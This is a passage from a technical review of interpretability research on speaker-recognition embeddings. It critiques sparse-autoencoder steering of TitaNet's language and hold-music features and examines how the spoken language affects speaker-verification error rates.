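A likely reason for the overshoot is that 1 is far above the latent's normal value in a Spanish recording. We can roughly estimate that value from the published means. English recordings start with the latent at 0, so a step of 1 changes the score by about 0.566. The score for Spanish recordings fell by 0.680. If the step from 0 to −1 accounts for 0.566 of that drop, the step from the normal value down to 0 accounts for the other 0.114, which puts the normal value at about 0.2. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for music. It assumes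 that the score changes in proportion to the step, which is only approximately true of cosine similarity.

OpenAI's design would also produce a value of about 0.2. Gao and colleagues scale both the inputs and the decoder's directions to length 1. If Pluth and colleagues did the same, and 20 latents at right angles to each other contributed equally to an embedding, each would have a value of $1/\sqrt{20}\approx 0.22$. Setting the latent to 1 would then add a vector as long as the whole embedding.

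"Off" is a questionable name for −1, because an inactive latent has the value 0. Negative values should never occur with a real recording. Gao and colleagues found that the scores TopK keeps are almost always positive, and their code, which Pluth and colleagues built on, also applies a ReLU to rule out negative ones. So the encoder probably can't produce −1, and the decoder probably never received it in training. Gao and colleagues also set a profanity latent in a language model to negative values, which made the model swear much less. Negative values are a reasonable way to exaggerate an effect, but they don't show what an embedding would look like without the feature.

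The estimate above suggests that setting the latents to 0 instead of −1 would have had a much smaller effect. The Spanish mean would have dropped from 0.160 to about 0.05 and the music mean from 0.505 to about 0.34, so both groups would have stayed on their own side. Latent 15 would account for a little under half of the gap between the languages, and latent 74 for about a fifth of the gap between music and voice. The rest would be spread over other latents. Rerunning the test with 0 would check this.

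Switching a feature on or off in TitaNet's embedding also differs from steering a language model, where researchers change a value in the middle of the model, later layers process the change, and the output text may or may not differ as expected. TitaNet's embedding is its final output, so no later layer processes the change. The test can fail only if researchers feed the altered embedding into something else, such as a verification decision or a speech synthesiser that takes its voice from the embedding.

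### The missing verification test

Gautam states twice that Pluth and colleagues steer the language and music features independently of identity. Pluth and colleagues' experiment doesn't support this, because they didn't measure how similar the steered embedding was to the original speaker's. The relative similarity $R$ only measures where an embedding lies between two group averages. If steering gave every caller the same average Spanish-speaker embedding, $R$ would still indicate success.

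Even a feature that has nothing to do with identity can upset verification if the step is large. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and steering adds a vector of length $\delta$ at right angles to them. If $c$ is the cosine similarity of two recordings before steering, it becomes

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}\quad\text{if one is steered,}\qquad \frac{c+\delta^2}{1+\delta^2}\quad\text{if both are.}$$

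With Stan's average TitaNet scores as the starting point, the formulas give:

| Pair | No steering | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, one recording steered | 0.702 | 0.688 | 0.496 |
| Different people, both steered | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.566 |

With the larger step, recordings of two different people that have both been steered toward "Spanish" are more similar to each other than a person's original recording is to its steered version. A system with a similarity threshold of 0.3 would accept the two people as the same speaker. A step of natural size changes almost nothing. How much steering affects identity therefore depends on the size of the step as well as the feature.

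A proper test would use pairs of recordings, some from one person and some from two, and compare verification scores:

1. Pass every embedding through the autoencoder without changing any latent, and score the pairs. This measures the damage from rebuilding alone, which was considerable when Noé and colleagues rebuilt x-vectors.
2. Steer one recording in each pair to a value that the latent has in real recordings, or to 0, and score the pairs again with the threshold unchanged.
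3. Steer both recordings in each pair and score them again.
4. Repeat the last two steps with many random directions in place of the latent's, keeping the length of each step the same.

Random directions are the baseline. In 192 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given embedding, with a cosine of typically about ±0.07, so it produces roughly the losses in the table. If the Spanish latent makes the system reject more genuine pairs than random directions do, its direction overlaps with what identifies the speaker.

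Some overlap would not be surprising, since the latent's direction comes from the voices of particular callers. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) examined this problem for emotions in a model that listens and speaks at the same time, using recordings of ten speakers to derive a direction for each emotion. Directions for different emotions looked alike, but about a third of the similarity was due to the shared voices and disappeared when the directions being compared came from different speakers.

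The control matters because a push in an irrelevant direction can also lower similarity to the original speaker, so a drop alone is weak evidence about a particular feature. *Decodability Is Not Controllability* (2026) steered generated speech from one speaker's voice towards another's, and compared the chosen direction with random directions and with directions at right angles to it, using steps of equal length. At one point in the network, the chosen direction raised similarity to the target speaker by about 0.34 more than either control, but at another it did no better than the controls. The steps at right angles also lowered similarity to the original speaker by 0.195 without bringing the voice any closer to the target.

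### Accent steering with a verification check

*Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (Yang and Hansen, 2026) comes closest to the missing test, although Yang and Hansen steered a speech synthesiser rather than a speaker embedding. The synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS, imitates a voice from a short sample and normally copies the accent as well. They averaged the model's internal activity for four American speakers and for four Mandarin speakers with accented English, then subtracted the American average from the Mandarin one. They subtracted the resulting direction from the model's activity while it generated new speech in a Mandarin speaker's voice.

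The accent changed as intended. In the larger of two models, an accent classifier labelled 1% of the clips American before steering and 89% after. Yang and Hansen then used two speaker-recognition networks to check whether the clips still passed as the original speaker:

| Synthesiser | Recognition network | Similarity, before and after | Accepted, before and after | Accepted after, ignoring accent |
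|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Resemblyzer | 0.85, 0.73 | 99.3%, 73.1% | 96.7% |
| Smaller | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.69, 0.41 | 99.3%, 65.0% | 88.2% |
| Larger | Resemblyzer | 0.84, 0.76 | 98.0%, 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Larger | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.70, 0.52 | 99.1%, 88.1% | 95.4% |

With ordinary scoring, the networks rejected between 12% and 35% of the steered clips. For the last column, Yang and Hansen removed the directions that separate the average embeddings of seven accents and set new thresholds. Most of the rejected clips then passed. They conclude that the rejections were largely due to the accent, and that steering preserves the speaker's voice.

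The last column is probably too favourable, because each accent's average came from only four speakers, including the people in the test. After the removal, a classifier for the seven accents had an F1 of 0% on speakers it hadn't trained on, far below the 14% or so expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the removal. Removing the differences makes the averages of all seven accents coincide. If one of an accent's four speakers lies to one side of that common point, the other three must on average lie to the opposite side, and a classifier trained on those three will get the fourth wrong. The removal therefore also deleted anything else the four Mandarin speakers happened to have in common, and it could have hidden a real change in their voices.

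A listening test also suggests that steering preserved the speakers' voices. Thirteen people compared 20 original samples with the synthesised versions, and their average rating for voice similarity fell modestly after steering but stayed above 4.1 out of 5. However, doubling the steering strength caused what Yang and Hansen call a drastic change of speaker identity.

They also tried to keep individual voices out of the accent direction by randomly altering the pitch and resonances of the speech samples they derived it from. This raised similarity to the original speaker from 0.70 to 0.73 with 40 samples and from 0.75 to 0.76 with 4,000, but the steered speech sounded American slightly less often.

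### Steering other speech models

Several research teams have used sparse autoencoders to steer models that produce sound. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied five neural codecs, which are networks that compress speech into a sequence of numbers and turn it back into audio. For each trait, they compared two groups, such as women and men. For each group, they picked 30 latents that were active more often in that group than in the other. They then changed the values of these latents wherever the latents were active and ran classifiers on the resulting audio.

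Unlike Pluth and colleagues, they included a setting of 0, which switches off the chosen latents of both groups. For women's voices, this sharply lowered the classifier's probability of "female" in all five codecs, so steering can work without negative values, at least with up to 60 latents at once. In Mimi, one of the codecs, changing random latents left the judgements of sex almost unchanged and affected age and accent less than changing the chosen latents did.

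Other traits were harder to steer. Steering made older speakers sound younger in every codec, but it worked poorly for making young speakers sound old. Even the best codec reached an average estimated age of only 52. Larger steps didn't reliably strengthen the effect and sometimes reversed it. Steering also generally made the words harder for a speech recogniser to transcribe and lowered the predicted sound quality. The researchers conclude that the latents do not fully separate the traits from other information. Pluth and colleagues could not have detected this from a score between two averages.

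Single latents had strong effects in the synthesiser CosyVoice3. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) tested each one on 40 voices reading 10 texts. One latent raised the probability of laughter, as judged by a classifier, from 0.015 to 0.791. Steering another in one direction increased the amount of speech in a clip from 3.96 seconds to 10.57, and steering it in the other reduced it to 2.75, with the same words. A third moved the probability that a voice was male from 0.629 to 0.944 or 0.063, depending on the direction. This third latent can't be independent of identity, because a voice that changes sex no longer sounds like the same person.

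*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) steered a happiness latent while keeping the text and the speaker fixed. It measured similarity to the intended emotion, errors in the words, and similarity to the speaker. These measures would also suit TitaNet.

A feature can also track a property closely without controlling it. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) found examples of this in WavLM, a general-purpose speech network. They took the directions along which its output varied most, moved recordings along one direction at a time, and turned the result back into sound. The direction that correlated with pitch could shift a voice's average pitch from 100 to 300 hertz while loudness changed by only 5 decibels, but beyond four standard deviations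 the pitch hardly moved any further. Other directions correlated with shimmer, a small irregularity in loudness, and with the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, but moving along them produced no systematic change in either property.

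## Do other ways of taking speaker embeddings apart agree?

The Spanish and hold-music features come from one method applied to one network, which Pluth and colleagues had tuned on telephone speech. If language is a major direction in speaker embeddings generally, other methods should find it in other networks. Several methods have found something close to it, but none cleanly separates language from accent or nationality.

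### Thirty-five components that people can hear

*LISE*, short for Listenable Interpretable Speaker Embeddings, describes a way to rebuild an embedding from a few dozen components. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns the components without labels. Each of the $K$ columns of a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ is one component, and the list $\mathbf{c}$ gives the weight of each component in a particular embedding $\mathbf{e}$:

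$$\hat{\mathbf{e}}=\mathbf{W}\mathbf{c},\quad \mathbf{c}\ge 0,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{W}^\top\mathbf{W}-\mathbf{I}\rVert_F^2$$

The first term of the loss is the rebuilding error. The second pushes the components to have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. Any number of components can be active at once, but no weight can be negative, so one component can't cancel another.

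This makes a verification score easy to break down. If the components are exactly at right angles, the cosine similarity of two rebuilt embeddings is

$$\cos(\hat{\mathbf{e}}_1,\hat{\mathbf{e}}_2)=\sum_k \frac{c_{1k}\,c_{2k}}{\lVert\mathbf{c}_1\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}_2\rVert}$$

and each term is the contribution of one component. The directions in a sparse autoencoder usually overlap, so pairs of different latents also contribute and the sum is harder to interpret.

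The researchers trained LISE on 5,994 VoxCeleb2 speakers, using one average embedding for each, and settled on 35 components. They then measured the EER of the rebuilt embeddings on VoxCeleb1:

| Embedding | x-vector | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.30% | 1.80% |
| LISE | 3.08% | 2.10% |
| Principal components | 3.02% | 3.28% |
| Binary codes | 3.34% | 2.50% |

Principal components are the directions along which the embeddings vary most. The binary codes replace the embedding with a longer list of zeros and ones. The researchers call LISE's loss of accuracy negligible, but the error rate rises by about a third for x-vectors and a sixth for ECAPA-TDNN. Going from 35 to 50 components barely helped with x-vectors, so some of what identifies a speaker must be spread thinly over many other directions.

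To test whether people can hear the components, the researchers ranked all the speakers by their weight on each one. Listeners first heard the top three and bottom three speakers, and knew which were which. They then heard two or three new speakers from the next three places at either end of the ranking and had to say which group they belonged to. Across all the components, 25 listeners were right 83.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for principal components and 49.0% for binary codes. Guessing would give 50%.

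The two ends of a LISE component usually sound different, but the difference may often be the speaker's sex. The paper gives listeners' descriptions of the five components they recognised best, and four of those descriptions mention sex, for example "Slower-paced female" and "Male, creaky voice". If the speakers at the top of a ranking were all women and those at the bottom were half women and half men, a listener who went by sex alone would be right 75% of the time.

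Principal components offer this shortcut less often. Their weights are uncorrelated across speakers, so once one component has captured the difference between men and women, the others carry little of it. LISE requires only that the directions be at right angles, so its weights can be correlated, and many of its components could each represent a type of woman's or man's voice. Repeating the test with speakers of one sex would show how much listeners can hear besides the speaker's sex.

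The binary codes had a different disadvantage. If the researchers coded each speaker once, many speakers would have tied for first place, and the choice of the top three would have been arbitrary. Still, the poor score is not very surprising. *Using gender, phonation and age to interpret automatically discovered speech attributes* (Millot, Ponchard and colleagues, 2025), which studies binary codes for forensic use, also describes their meaning as unclear.

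### Language, accent or nationality?

*LISE* mentions in passing that 3 of the 35 components capture language patterns rather than characteristics of the voice. It attributes this to the non-English speakers in VoxCeleb and doesn't explain how the three were identified. The finding is still useful support for a language direction, because the networks, recordings and method all differ from those of Pluth and colleagues. Language probably accounts for a fair amount of the variation between speakers, since it takes up three of only 35 components.

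However, these components have the same ambiguity as the Spanish latent in TitaNet. LISE learned from averages of roughly 180 clips per speaker, and most of those speakers presumably spoke only one language in their clips. So a component that separates Korean speakers from English speakers could represent the language, the accent or any other difference between the two groups.

The averaging also nearly removes music that plays in only a few of a person's clips, so the lack of any reported music component in LISE is no evidence against the hold-music feature.

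Nationality appears with a third method, single-linkage clustering, which starts with every embedding in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the closest members. In *Interpreting hierarchical organisation of speaker embeddings*, Xu, Wang and Plumbley (2026) used this method, then looked for the class of speaker that best matched each cluster. Speaker identity, sex and nationality matched well. Nationality overlaps with both language and accent, so this result doesn't separate them either.

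Evidence from a single language, English, suggests that accent matters a great deal. In *Interpreting the Dimensions of Speaker Embedding Space*, Huckvale computed ECAPA-TDNN embeddings for 10,000 speakers with accents from around the world. Huckvale then compressed the embeddings with UMAP, a nonlinear method that tries to keep near neighbours together, and found that using more than six dimensions didn't improve the result.

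Huckvale then tried to predict each dimension from nine acoustic measures and the speaker's age and sex. Two dimensions that clearly reflected sex were easy to predict, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98. A third had a correlation of only 0.28, which rose to 0.62 when Huckvale added the speaker's accent, sorted into eight broad groups. The recordings are all in English, so a difference in language can't explain the improvement. The three language components in LISE and the Spanish latent in TitaNet could therefore depend heavily on accent.

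These studies also provide weak evidence that sex and language are entangled. The first principal components in Huckvale's data worked differently for men and women. Xu and colleagues matched clusters to combined classes such as British men. The larger TitaNet autoencoders had one latent for Spanish-speaking men and another for Spanish-speaking women. These results would be expected if a language or accent shifts men's and women's embeddings in somewhat different directions, although clustering would produce combined groups even without this, as long as sex and nationality both affect the embeddings.

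### Do voices vary too smoothly for sparse autoencoders?

*LISE* argues that sparse autoencoders suit text but not voices. Text contains thousands of distinct things, such as words, people and places, and any one sentence involves only a few. People have far fewer words for voices. The paper cites two studies that list 24 and 44 descriptions, such as "dark" and "bright". These qualities also vary by degree, and most voices lie somewhere between dark and bright, so a long list of features that are either present or absent would describe them badly.

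Part of this argument oversimplifies sparse autoencoders. An active latent can take any positive value, so it can represent how bright a voice is. A sparse autoencoder also doesn't need thousands of latents. Pluth and colleagues used 200 in their main example.

The argument is stronger for weak values, because TopK can set a latent to zero even if the property is still partly there. If the lowest score kept is 0.30, a latent for brightness that scores 0.31 in one recording and 0.29 in another is active only in the first, even though the two voices are almost equally bright. The cut-off affects Spanish and hold music less, because a recording usually either has them or doesn't. This may be why Pluth and colleagues found those two features but couldn't see how the latents encoded pitch or loudness.

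*LISE* did not test its argument directly, because its comparison included no sparse autoencoder. In *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations*, Saget, Dugué and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on speaker embeddings. They used TopK, *SPINE* (2017), which was made for word embeddings, and *DINE* (2023), which was made for embeddings of the nodes in a network. They scored how interpretable the resulting dimensions were, using measures with and without labels, and concluded that sparsity and orthogonality (keeping directions at right angles) are comparable ways to get interpretable dimensions.

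That makes it hard to argue that sparse autoencoders are unsuitable for voices. But Saget and colleagues computed their scores, while the main evidence for LISE comes from listeners. A dimension can match a label even if no one can hear what it stands for. Running the LISE listening test on TopK latents would compare the two approaches directly.

A method from Wang and colleagues' study of audio codecs could also test the claim about smooth variation. They predicted accent twice, once from which latents were active and once from how strongly they were active. Doing the same for pitch in TitaNet would show whether the autoencoder represents pitch as a graded quantity or sorts it into bins.

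### The claim about TitaNet's last 100 numbers

Gautam claims that the last 100 of the 192 numbers in the small TitaNet's embedding mainly encode language and sex. If this is true, the embedding would be much easier to take apart. The evidence is that verification worked equally well without those 100 numbers for a group of mostly male Hindi speakers.

However, neither TitaNet's training loss nor its random starting weights favour any position in the embedding. Some training methods make the first numbers more important by training with shortened embeddings, but Koluguri and colleagues describe nothing like that for TitaNet. The first 92 numbers are therefore in effect a random selection, and information about language and sex is very unlikely to have concentrated in the other 100 by chance.

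The test could easily have missed the loss of some useful information, because it barely distinguished the large TitaNet from the small one. On VoxCeleb1, the large model makes about 40% fewer errors than the small one. On Gautam's recordings, the two were nearly equal on a controlled benchmark, at 29.62% and 29.83%, and the small model was slightly better on live calls.

When most people in a population share a language and a sex, it is also hard to tell which numbers vary with either. Gautam acknowledges that the result may not carry over to more diverse users.

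The paper gives no results for the last 100 numbers alone or for random sets of 92. Testing the last 100 alone would be decisive. If they hold little besides language and sex, verification with them should have an EER near 50% among male Hindi speakers. If the order is arbitrary, they should do about as well as the first 92. Until someone runs this test, the safer conclusion is that the embedding has more numbers than that service needs, which agrees with how well 35 components worked in *LISE*.

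### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Results from language models have made many researchers doubt the value of sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared them with plain probes on 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. According to the summary in *Position* (2026), by Peng, Movva and colleagues, classifiers that used the autoencoders' latents did no better than those that used the model's original activations, even when the data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

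Peng and colleagues also describe a second study, of 500 concepts. Logistic regression and three other simple methods detected the concepts better than a sparse autoencoder did, and asking the model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with a latent. After results like these, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

An autoencoder computes its latents from the original activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack, and they usually lose some. This is the basic reason for the detection results, and it applies to TitaNet too.

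A good rebuilding score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They built lists of 100 numbers from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four designs of autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. TopK, which Pluth and colleagues used, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common directions.

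This result is moderately reassuring for the TitaNet findings, because Spanish and hold music were presumably fairly common in the support centre's calls, and TopK recovers common features best. But it also suggests that rarer properties, such as a language that only a few callers speak, could be in the embedding without having their own latent.

Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare trained autoencoders with baselines in which some of the weights stayed at or near their random starting values. The baselines did almost as well. They scored 0.87 against the trained autoencoders' 0.90 for how easily the latents could be explained, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in a model without disturbing others.

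The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the mildest baseline still allowed a good deal of learning. It let each decoder direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, but a 37-degree turn is enough to give a direction a cosine of about 0.6 with any chosen target. The two stricter baselines, which froze the encoder or the decoder completely, don't have this weakness. They would also take little compute to try on TitaNet. One could fix 200 random decoder directions, train the rest of the autoencoder, and measure how well its best latent detects Spanish.

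### Would another training run find the same latents?

An autoencoder starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on a language model and changed only the starting weights. 30% of the latents appeared in every run. TopK autoencoders, the design that Pluth and colleagues chose, were less stable than those with a ReLU.

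Small autoencoders are much more stable across runs than large ones. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two runs shared 91.8% of their latents when each had 512, 87.0% when each had 4,096, and 54.5% when each had 32,768. An autoencoder with 200 latents might do at least as well, although this also depends on the data.

*AudioSAE* measured stability for two general speech networks, HuBERT and Whisper, and reports that more than half of the latents recur when the random start changes. This is not true of every layer. Each autoencoder had 6,144 latents, and for HuBERT the published counts work out as follows:

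| HuBERT layer | Latents that recur | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

The two networks shared few latents. In the layers the paper lists, at most 180 of the 6,144 latents (about 3%) had a counterpart in the other network. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the networks were trained. TitaNet's latents may therefore not carry over to another speaker-recognition network, even if both encode language in some form.

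Pluth and colleagues don't report a test with different random starts, but their grid of autoencoders provides some evidence about which latents recur. Nearly all of the autoencoders had a latent for music, and Spanish appeared repeatedly, either as a single latent or as separate latents for male and female speakers. This fits the general pattern in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, where common features with a clear meaning tend to recur and rare ones vary. The many latents that matched nothing audible are more likely to change from run to run.

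Unstable latents may still be meaningful. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that they contribute little individually but often belong to a group of directions that does recur. Suppose some aspect of the voice varies within a plane that has no natural axes. One run may describe the plane with two latents and the next with two others at different angles, so both runs find the same plane even though no single latent matches. If variation between voices is as smooth as *LISE* claims, much of it could be like this, and comparing groups of latents would then be more informative than comparing them one by one.

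*Aligned Training* (2026) ties the weights that detect each latent to the direction the latent adds in the decoder. In a test on a language model, this made the latents from separate runs more alike, including with TopK.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

A latent that recurs in every training run can still fail on different audio. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues examined seven audio networks using sparse autoencoders and deliberately damaged recordings. When they damaged the audio given to a version of Whisper, its embedding kept roughly the same direction, but the latents that a classifier relied on stopped activating. This network's score dropped the most of the seven. Pluth and colleagues tested their latents only on calls to one support centre, so their Spanish latent might also fail to activate for Spanish on a noisier line, even if the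 embedding barely changes.

Batra and colleagues also found that some networks concentrate information in far fewer latents than others. In CLAP-HTSAT, a network that matches sounds with text, about eight latents on average held most of the evidence for a label. The speech networks spread it over many more latents, which often responded to several unrelated things. *AudioSAE* reports a similar spread. Between 10 and 150 latents were enough to identify properties such as the speaker's sex, but erasing a property completely took about 2,000. This spread fits the estimate that TitaNet's Spanish latent accounts for less than half of the gap between the languages.

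Peng and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders by arguing that the negative results all come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want, and a probe is the natural tool for those. They say sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because they produce a list of candidates that researchers can search. One team trained an autoencoder on embeddings of news headlines, picked out the latents that predicted how many people engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe them. The team could then check each description on freshly labelled headlines without using the autoencoder, so a latent that missed some examples would do little harm.

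Pluth and colleagues set out to use their autoencoder in this way, but their main results are for concepts they chose in advance. Their real discovery, which they hadn't been looking for, was that Spanish splits by the speaker's sex.

Discovery is harder with audio than with text, because a language model can read thousands of sentences and suggest what they share, while descriptions of sound are still crude. *AudioSAE* used a captioning model to describe its latents. The captions worked for ringing alarms and birdsong, but the one for a latent that responded to the syllable "ba" said only that a man was speaking. Speaker embeddings need much finer descriptions. One way to narrow the search would be to follow the headline study and start with the latents that predict verification errors, since there would be far fewer to listen to.

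## Does the spoken language change who the system takes the speaker to be?

Suppose every embedding is the sum of a speaker part and a language part. The speaker part has length 1, and different people's speaker parts are at right angles to each other. The language part has length 0.5, is at right angles to all the speaker parts, and points one way for Spanish and the opposite way for English. Every embedding then has a squared length of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the cosine similarities are:

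| | Same language | Different languages |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 1.25 / 1.25 = 1.00 | (1 − 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.60 |
| Different speakers | 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20 | −0.25 / 1.25 = −0.20 |

Without the language part, two recordings of one person would always score 1 and recordings of two people would always score 0. With it, a customer who enrolled in Spanish and calls in English scores 0.60, while a stranger calling in Spanish scores 0.20, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.40.

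A threshold of 0.40 would still sort every pair correctly, because the example leaves out everything else that varies between recordings. Suppose the scores scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.15. A bank that tests its system only on Spanish calls would put the threshold at 0.60, halfway between 0.20 and 1.00, where both error rates are about 0.4%. The system would then reject half of the genuine customers who enrolled in Spanish and call in English. With a threshold of 0.40, it would reject only 9% of these customers, but it would accept 9% of the Spanish-speaking impostors.

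A cross-lingual trial compares recordings in two languages. Speaker-recognition systems make more errors when the same person changes language, and they are also worse at telling two people apart when both speak the same language.

### Strangers who share a language

Reuter and Jessen (2025), in *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials*, examined only pairs of different speakers. They compared two ECAPA-TDNN networks, one trained on all of VoxCeleb and the other only on the English recordings in VoxCeleb2. One of their two test collections consisted of read sentences cut to five seconds, with 40 women, 40 men or both for each language. With the network trained on all of VoxCeleb, the average scores for two different women included:

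| First woman speaks | Second speaks the same language | Second speaks English | Highest score with another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.121 | – | 0.087 (Mandarin, Thai) |
| Spanish | 0.274 | 0.086 | 0.184 (Thai) |
| Russian | 0.293 | 0.077 | 0.245 (Croatian) |
| Mandarin | 0.392 | 0.087 | 0.298 (Korean) |
| Thai | 0.398 | 0.087 | 0.274 (Mandarin) |

Across all 14 languages in the published results, women who spoke the same language scored 0.28 on average, and women who spoke different languages scored 0.14. For 13 of the languages, the same-language average was higher than the average with any other language. For Bulgarian, it equaled the average with Russian. Related languages often scored high together, as Russian and Croatian did, but Spanish scored higher with Thai than with Portuguese.

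The low score for English probably comes from the training data. Most VoxCeleb speakers speak English, so the model had to learn to separate thousands of English speakers but only a few Thai speakers. With a single threshold for all languages, the system would therefore accept far more impostors among Thai speakers than among English speakers.

Embeddings may carry information about language because it helps the network tell training speakers apart. If so, a network trained only on English should learn less about languages. Reuter and Jessen measured the correlation between the speaker score and the similarity of the two languages, as judged by a separate language classifier. For cross-lingual pairs involving Mandarin, the correlation was 0.530 with the network trained on all of VoxCeleb and 0.250 with the English-only one. For Russian, it was 0.359 and 0.185. The differences were smaller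 on telephone speech, where the correlations for Russian were 0.549 and 0.404.

This supports the explanation, although the English-only network also had less training data and was less accurate on the standard VoxCeleb test. Even the English-only network gave the highest scores to strangers who spoke the same language, so the training data can't be the only cause. Languages also differ in which sounds they use and how often, and pooling averages over those sounds.

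### Why bilingual speakers are the decisive test

Two Thai speakers probably share more than their language. They may have similar accents and habits of speech, and the same people may have recorded them. High scores between them could reflect any of these similarities.

In the invented example, the language part could be replaced with a group part of the same length, which depends on where a person comes from and stays the same when they change language. Strangers from the same group would still score 0.20, and strangers from different groups would still score −0.20. The scores would differ only for bilingual people. Someone who changes language would score 1.00 against their own earlier recording, instead of 0.60.

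Real embeddings may contain both parts. If the language part has length $\lambda$ and the group part has length $\gamma$, the scores are:

$$\text{two people, same language and group:}\quad \frac{\lambda^2+\gamma^2}{1+\lambda^2+\gamma^2}$$

$$\text{one person, two languages:}\quad \frac{1+\gamma^2-\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2+\gamma^2}$$

The score for two people depends only on the sum $\lambda^2+\gamma^2$. If everyone speaks only the language of their group, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ can't be separated, however much data there is. Recordings of one person in two languages make it possible to separate them, because the score between those recordings falls below 1 only if $\lambda$ is greater than zero.

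The test has two limits. A person who grew up with both languages may have a native accent in each, so the accent changes along with the language. People may also record their two languages on different days or with different microphones, so a careful study would include a comparison of recordings that a person made in the same language on separate occasions.

### Error rates when people change language

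In *Tackling the Score Shift in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification by Exploiting Language Information*, Thienpondt, Desplanques and Demuynck (2021) found that their network underestimated the similarity of two recordings of the same person when the language differed between them. The network's equal error rate was 0.64% on the standard VoxCeleb1 test and 2.82% on a contest validation set with more emphasis on cross-lingual trials.

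Nam and colleagues built a larger test, VoxCeleb1-B, using the languages that annotators had identified in VoxCeleb1. It has 404,287 pairs in which one person speaks two languages, and as many in which two people speak the same language. This was the hardest combination in the invented example, with averages of 0.60 and 0.20. The EER of their larger network rose from 1.17% on the standard test to 5.96% on VoxCeleb1-B, and the EER of a smaller network rose from 2.24% to 9.69%.

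Language may not account for the whole increase. Nam and colleagues assumed that each person speaks only one language per video, so every same-speaker pair in their test comes from two different videos. The room and microphone could therefore have changed along with the language.

*TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete comparison. Participants had to decide whether two recordings came from the same person, without being told which languages the recordings were in. The recordings come from Mozilla Common Voice, for which volunteers read sentences aloud. The training data has 3,666 speakers and the development data has 808 more, each recorded in at least two of 40 languages. No pair combined a man and a woman.

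The official baseline is a ResNet of 34 layers that the organisers first trained on VoxCeleb2 and VoxBlink2, a larger collection from YouTube, and then on the TidyVoice training speakers. Oh, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *L-Proto*, tested the same type of network without the TidyVoice training. The table also gives the gap between the two averages in the invented example:

| One person's two recordings | Two people's recordings | Gap in the example | Baseline EER | EER without TidyVoice training |
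|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | Different languages | 1.20 | 0.88% | 0.95% |
| Different languages | Different languages | 0.80 | 1.79% | 1.56% |
| Same language | Same language | 0.80 | 2.97% | 2.81% |
| Different languages | Same language | 0.40 | 5.19% | 4.81% |
| All pairs | All pairs | | 3.07% | 2.88% |

The baseline's error rate was nearly six times as high for the hardest combination of speakers and languages as for the easiest, and these are the same two combinations as in the example. If language simply added to or subtracted from the score, the two in the middle would be equally hard, but strangers who shared a language caused more errors than this would predict. This is probably because same-language scores differ so much between languages, as Reuter and Jessen found, that no single threshold suits all of them.

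Each row has its own equal-error threshold. A working system has to use one threshold for everybody, so it could reject well over 5% of bilingual customers.

Ordinary training on multilingual speakers made no difference for this network, whose overall EER was 2.88% without it and 3.07% in the official baseline. Oh and colleagues reported that it lowered a 100-layer network's EER from 3.48% to 2.63%, but that network's EER in the hardest combination was still 4.70%.

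The way *TidyVoice* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) selected its speakers may make the effect of language look smaller than it is. Common Voice identifies contributors by account, and several people can share one account. *TidyVoice* ran a speaker-recognition network on 4,907 accounts with recordings in more than one language and removed 433 in which a significant number of pairs of recordings in different languages had a similarity score below 0.2. This catches shared accounts, but it also removes any individual speaker whose embedding changes greatly with the language, and a similar network would make the most errors on those speakers.

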